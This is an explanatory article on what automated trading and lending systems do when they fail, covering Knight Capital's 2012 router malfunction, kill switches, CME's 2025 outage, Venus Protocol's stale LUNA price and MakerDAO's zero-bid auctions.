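| Default | Waiting orders | The 500 futures | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The exchange withdraws them | Stay open | The protective order goes too |
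| Leave in place | Other traders can still accept them | Stay open, with protection | The prices on offer are out of date |
| Reduce the position | The exchange withdraws them | The exchange sells them after a set time | A forced sale at a bad price |

A sensible default would cancel orders that could enlarge a position and keep those that could only shrink it. An exchange cannot always tell which is which, because it sees only part of a firm's business. If the 500 futures offset shares that the firm has sold elsewhere, selling the futures would increase its risk. The firm has to make the distinction itself, for example by marking its protective orders to survive a disconnection and letting the exchange cancel the rest.

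### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, would have been far better off disconnected from the market on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the firm's losses to one of eight servers.

The servers ran a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg.

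In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. When 212 customer orders reached that server, the old Power Peg code began sending smaller orders, with no count to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached the router. The router was in effect still following its last instructions, although no cable had failed.

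In 45 minutes the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales (sales of shares it did not own). It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions built up at an even rate, they passed that limit in less than a second.

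The engineers instead looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is a common fallback, but here the earlier version was causing the problem.

If halting the router for ten minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, and letting it malfunction for ten minutes cost $100 million, then halting was worthwhile once the chance of a malfunction exceeded about 1%, the same threshold as for the warehouse robot. Senior staff saw large unexplained positions appear at the opening, so the chance was surely much higher. Halting would still have left Knight with the positions the router had already built up, which is a reason to halt automatically instead of waiting for a diagnosis.

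### What a kill switch has to do

The SEC (2013) described its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, as requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

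The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and said Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though the SEC's summary of the rule does not mention a kill switch by name. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to consider the same points, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

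The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, were more explicit. They required firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Like cancel-on-disconnect, it cancels orders but does not close positions.

A kill switch has to block new orders as well as cancel waiting ones. Cancelling alone would have achieved little at Knight, because the router would have sent more orders. A firm's own switch needs a working link to the exchange, so it cannot replace cancel-on-disconnect, which the exchange operates. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have helped Knight, because its router stayed in contact with the exchange.

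### CME's ten-hour halt

An exchange can lose contact with all of its customers at once. CME emailed clients at 8:41 p.m. Chicago time on 27 November 2025 to say that its futures and options markets had halted. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that an oil trader in Singapore thought the email was a hoax because prices were still arriving, while a trader in London thought his Wi-Fi was at fault. The Singapore trader's screen froze a few minutes later.

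The cause was overheating, not a network partition. CME's computers are in CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reported that workers there had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The temperature inside passed 38°C. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), citing a confidential analysis, reported that CyrusOne had first warned its clients of problems at 4:19 that morning.

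CME's recovery plan called for a move to its backup site near New York, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Doherty and colleagues report that, according to a person with direct knowledge, CME stayed in Aurora because its information indicated that the outage would be brief. The markets were down for more than ten hours.

GitHub had made the opposite mistake in 2018, when its software moved databases across the country because of a 43-second break in the connection. A waiting limit set in advance can limit the harm from either mistake, even if nobody can predict how long an outage will last. Suppose a move does as much harm as three hours of outage. With perfect foresight, CME would wait out any shorter outage and move at once in a longer one, so it would never lose more than the equivalent of three hours. Without foresight, it can wait three hours and then move. If the outage ends before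 then, waiting was the best choice. Otherwise, CME loses the equivalent of six hours, which is twice the loss with perfect foresight but still much less than ten. The rule requires a fair estimate of how much harm a move does and a backup that works.

A move also disrupts customers' orders. CME cuts every connection and deletes all open orders except those marked "good till cancelled" or "good till date" (CME Group, *Order Entry Path DR Process*). Until four days before the outage, a move would have deleted those as well. CME Group (2025) announced the change, which also lets surviving orders keep their place in the queue.

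Before one of CME's currency markets reopened, the broker IG told its customers that CME would cancel orders valid only for that day and keep the "good till cancelled" orders it had acknowledged (*Pricing issue with CME exchange*, 2025). A trader with no acknowledgement could not tell whether CME had received the order.

CME's customers kept their positions during the outage but had few ways to change them. One fund manager traded government bonds directly instead, and found fewer offers and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Chepkova (2025) reported in *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* that some brokers quoted their clients prices based on internal data while CME's prices were frozen. Their clients could keep trading, but how safely depended on the accuracy of the brokers' estimates.

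CME had two more major outages, on 27 January and 25 February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading*. On 25 November 2026, a technical fault led Intercontinental Exchange, a competitor, to close some of its markets. Its notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Intercontinental Exchange* (2026), said that all unexecuted orders in those markets had stopped working and that traders would have to reactivate them. A firm with protective orders at both exchanges therefore cannot assume that both will handle those orders the same way during a closure.

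On 15 October 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's site in Carteret, New Jersey, caused gaps in both its main price feed and the duplicate, because both came from that site. Nasdaq told clients to switch to feeds from Chicago, according to *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted* (Biswas, 2026). A program that misses updates may keep using the last price it received, which can be more dangerous than having no price.

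### The frozen price at Venus

In October 2011, before its router failed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning. The SEC noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

In May 2022 a stale price caused a larger loss at Venus, a lending protocol. A lending protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It lends one kind of token against a deposit of another, called collateral. It needs market prices to decide how much to lend, and services called oracles supply them from outside the blockchain.

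Venus Protocol took its price for LUNA, a token then collapsing, from the oracle service Chainlink. At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, the price fell to a minimum set in the Chainlink feed, and the feed stopped at $0.107. According to Venus's own account, the LUNA market continued operating while the real price kept falling. The team noticed the difference four hours later, when LUNA was worth about one cent, and paused the protocol at about 15:15.

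By then two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA. Venus valued the deposits at over $24 million, but at one cent per LUNA they were worth about $2.3 million. The accounts borrowed about $13.5 million against them, according to a Venus statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. Venus later put its shortfall at about $14.2 million, which is probably more accurate than the $11 million in early reports.

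Let P₀ be the frozen price, P the market price and k the share of the collateral's value that the protocol will lend. Anyone can buy a token for P, deposit it and borrow kP₀. Taking the loan and never repaying it is profitable when

P < kP₀.

The two accounts borrowed about 55% of the value that Venus had assigned to their deposits. Venus priced LUNA at $0.107, so they received about 5.9 cents per token, and abandoning a loan became profitable once the market price fell below that amount. Someone who bought LUNA at one cent could borrow almost six cents against each token.

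When Chainlink's price feed for LUNA stopped, Venus kept using the last value. The automatic circuit breaker that stopped the feed was meant as a safeguard, but it endangered the protocol that relied on the feed. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, a commentary on the losses, argues that Chainlink should have lowered the minimum price once LUNA clearly would not recover. It also holds each project responsible for understanding the feeds it uses. That seems right, because only the lender can decide what to do when a price is missing.

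Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, lost about $8.3 million in the same way. It could not react in time because it had a timelock, a mandatory delay before any change takes effect. A timelock protects users from a hijacked administrator, but it should not delay an emergency stop. Venus could pause at once but had to wait 48 hours after a vote to resume. This is better because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

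### How long a lender can trust an old price

The time for which an old price is safe depends on how fast the collateral can lose value. If its price can fall by at most a fraction x each hour, a loan of k times the old value stays covered for t hours as long as

(1 − x)^t > k.

Venus took almost six hours to pause. With k at 0.55, a lender has about five and a half hours if the token can lose 10% an hour, but only 52 minutes if it can lose half its value in an hour, as a collapsing token might.

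Venus promised to monitor both the age of each price and its difference from other prices. Both checks are necessary because a feed can keep sending new messages with the wrong price. If either check failed, the system would alert the operators and switch to a second feed. If there was no second feed, it would pause only the affected market. This is a good order of defaults because it doesn't stop all lending over one bad price. Venus also planned to cover the shortfall over time from a reserve fund of $15 million.

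Wrong prices have caused losses at Venus since then. A market fall in October 2025 left it with about $1.38 million of unpaid debt, largely because its price for the token CAKE differed from the market price, according to Chaos Labs' *Market Volatility Risk Update* (2025). Fees and interest more than covered this loss.

### MakerDAO's auctions without rival bids

The failure at MakerDAO, another lending protocol, in March 2020 was a lack of bids in its auctions. Borrowers deposited tokens such as ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, as collateral and received Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the collateral fell too far in value, the protocol auctioned it for Dai to cover the loan. It relied on automated bidders called keepers to compete for the collateral.

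On 12 and 13 March, ether lost more than half its value and the Ethereum network became congested. Transactions arrived late or failed, and fees rose sharply. Borrowers struggled to add collateral or repay their loans in time. About 1,200 loans went to auction in 4,447 lots.

Only about four keepers were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). One had technical trouble that the congestion made worse, and another ran out of Dai for several hours. The other two began bidding zero. Many of these bids won because no competing bid arrived before the auctions closed. ForkLog cites a research firm's count of 1,462 auctions won with zero bids, about a third of the total.

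Suppose a borrower has deposited ether worth $150 and owes 100 Dai. In a normal auction, a keeper pays 100 Dai for part of the ether and the borrower gets the rest back, less a penalty. If a zero bid wins, the keeper takes all of the ether, the borrower gets nothing back, and the protocol has 100 Dai in circulation with no collateral behind it. Winners with zero bids took over $8 million worth of ether, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. MakerDAO's shortfall was about 5.4 million Dai.

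The auction rules treated the absence of rival bids as evidence that nobody would pay more. During congestion, rival bids may be absent only because they cannot get through. Suppose one honest keeper has a 10% chance of delivering a bid in any ten minutes. A zero bid then wins a ten-minute auction 90% of the time, a one-hour auction 53% of the time and a six-hour auction about 2% of the time. In practice, successive periods would not be independent, because congestion can last for hours. Longer auctions also tie up the keepers' Dai for longer, which matters when they are short of it.

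MakerDAO's price updates were also delayed, which helped some participants by giving borrowers more time to save their deposits and keepers more time to find Dai. The stale price postponed auctions that were going badly, whereas at Venus a stale price let people take out loans that the protocol should have refused.

MakerDAO's token holders soon voted to change the auction settings to suit the network's capacity. They also accepted the dollar-pegged token USDC as collateral, so that not every deposit would fall with the crypto market. To fill the shortfall, the protocol created and sold 20,980 of its own MKR tokens for 5.3 million Dai, which spread the loss among existing holders by diluting their share.

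The foundation behind MakerDAO also said it would work on tools to freeze auctions in an emergency. A freeze leaves the protocol holding collateral that may lose more value. In the example above, if ether fell another 40% during the freeze, the $150 deposit would be worth $90 and the protocol would be short by 10 Dai, compared with 100 after a zero bid. If the collateral were LUNA and lost nearly all its value within the day, the freeze would save almost nothing, and accepting any reasonable bid at once would be better.
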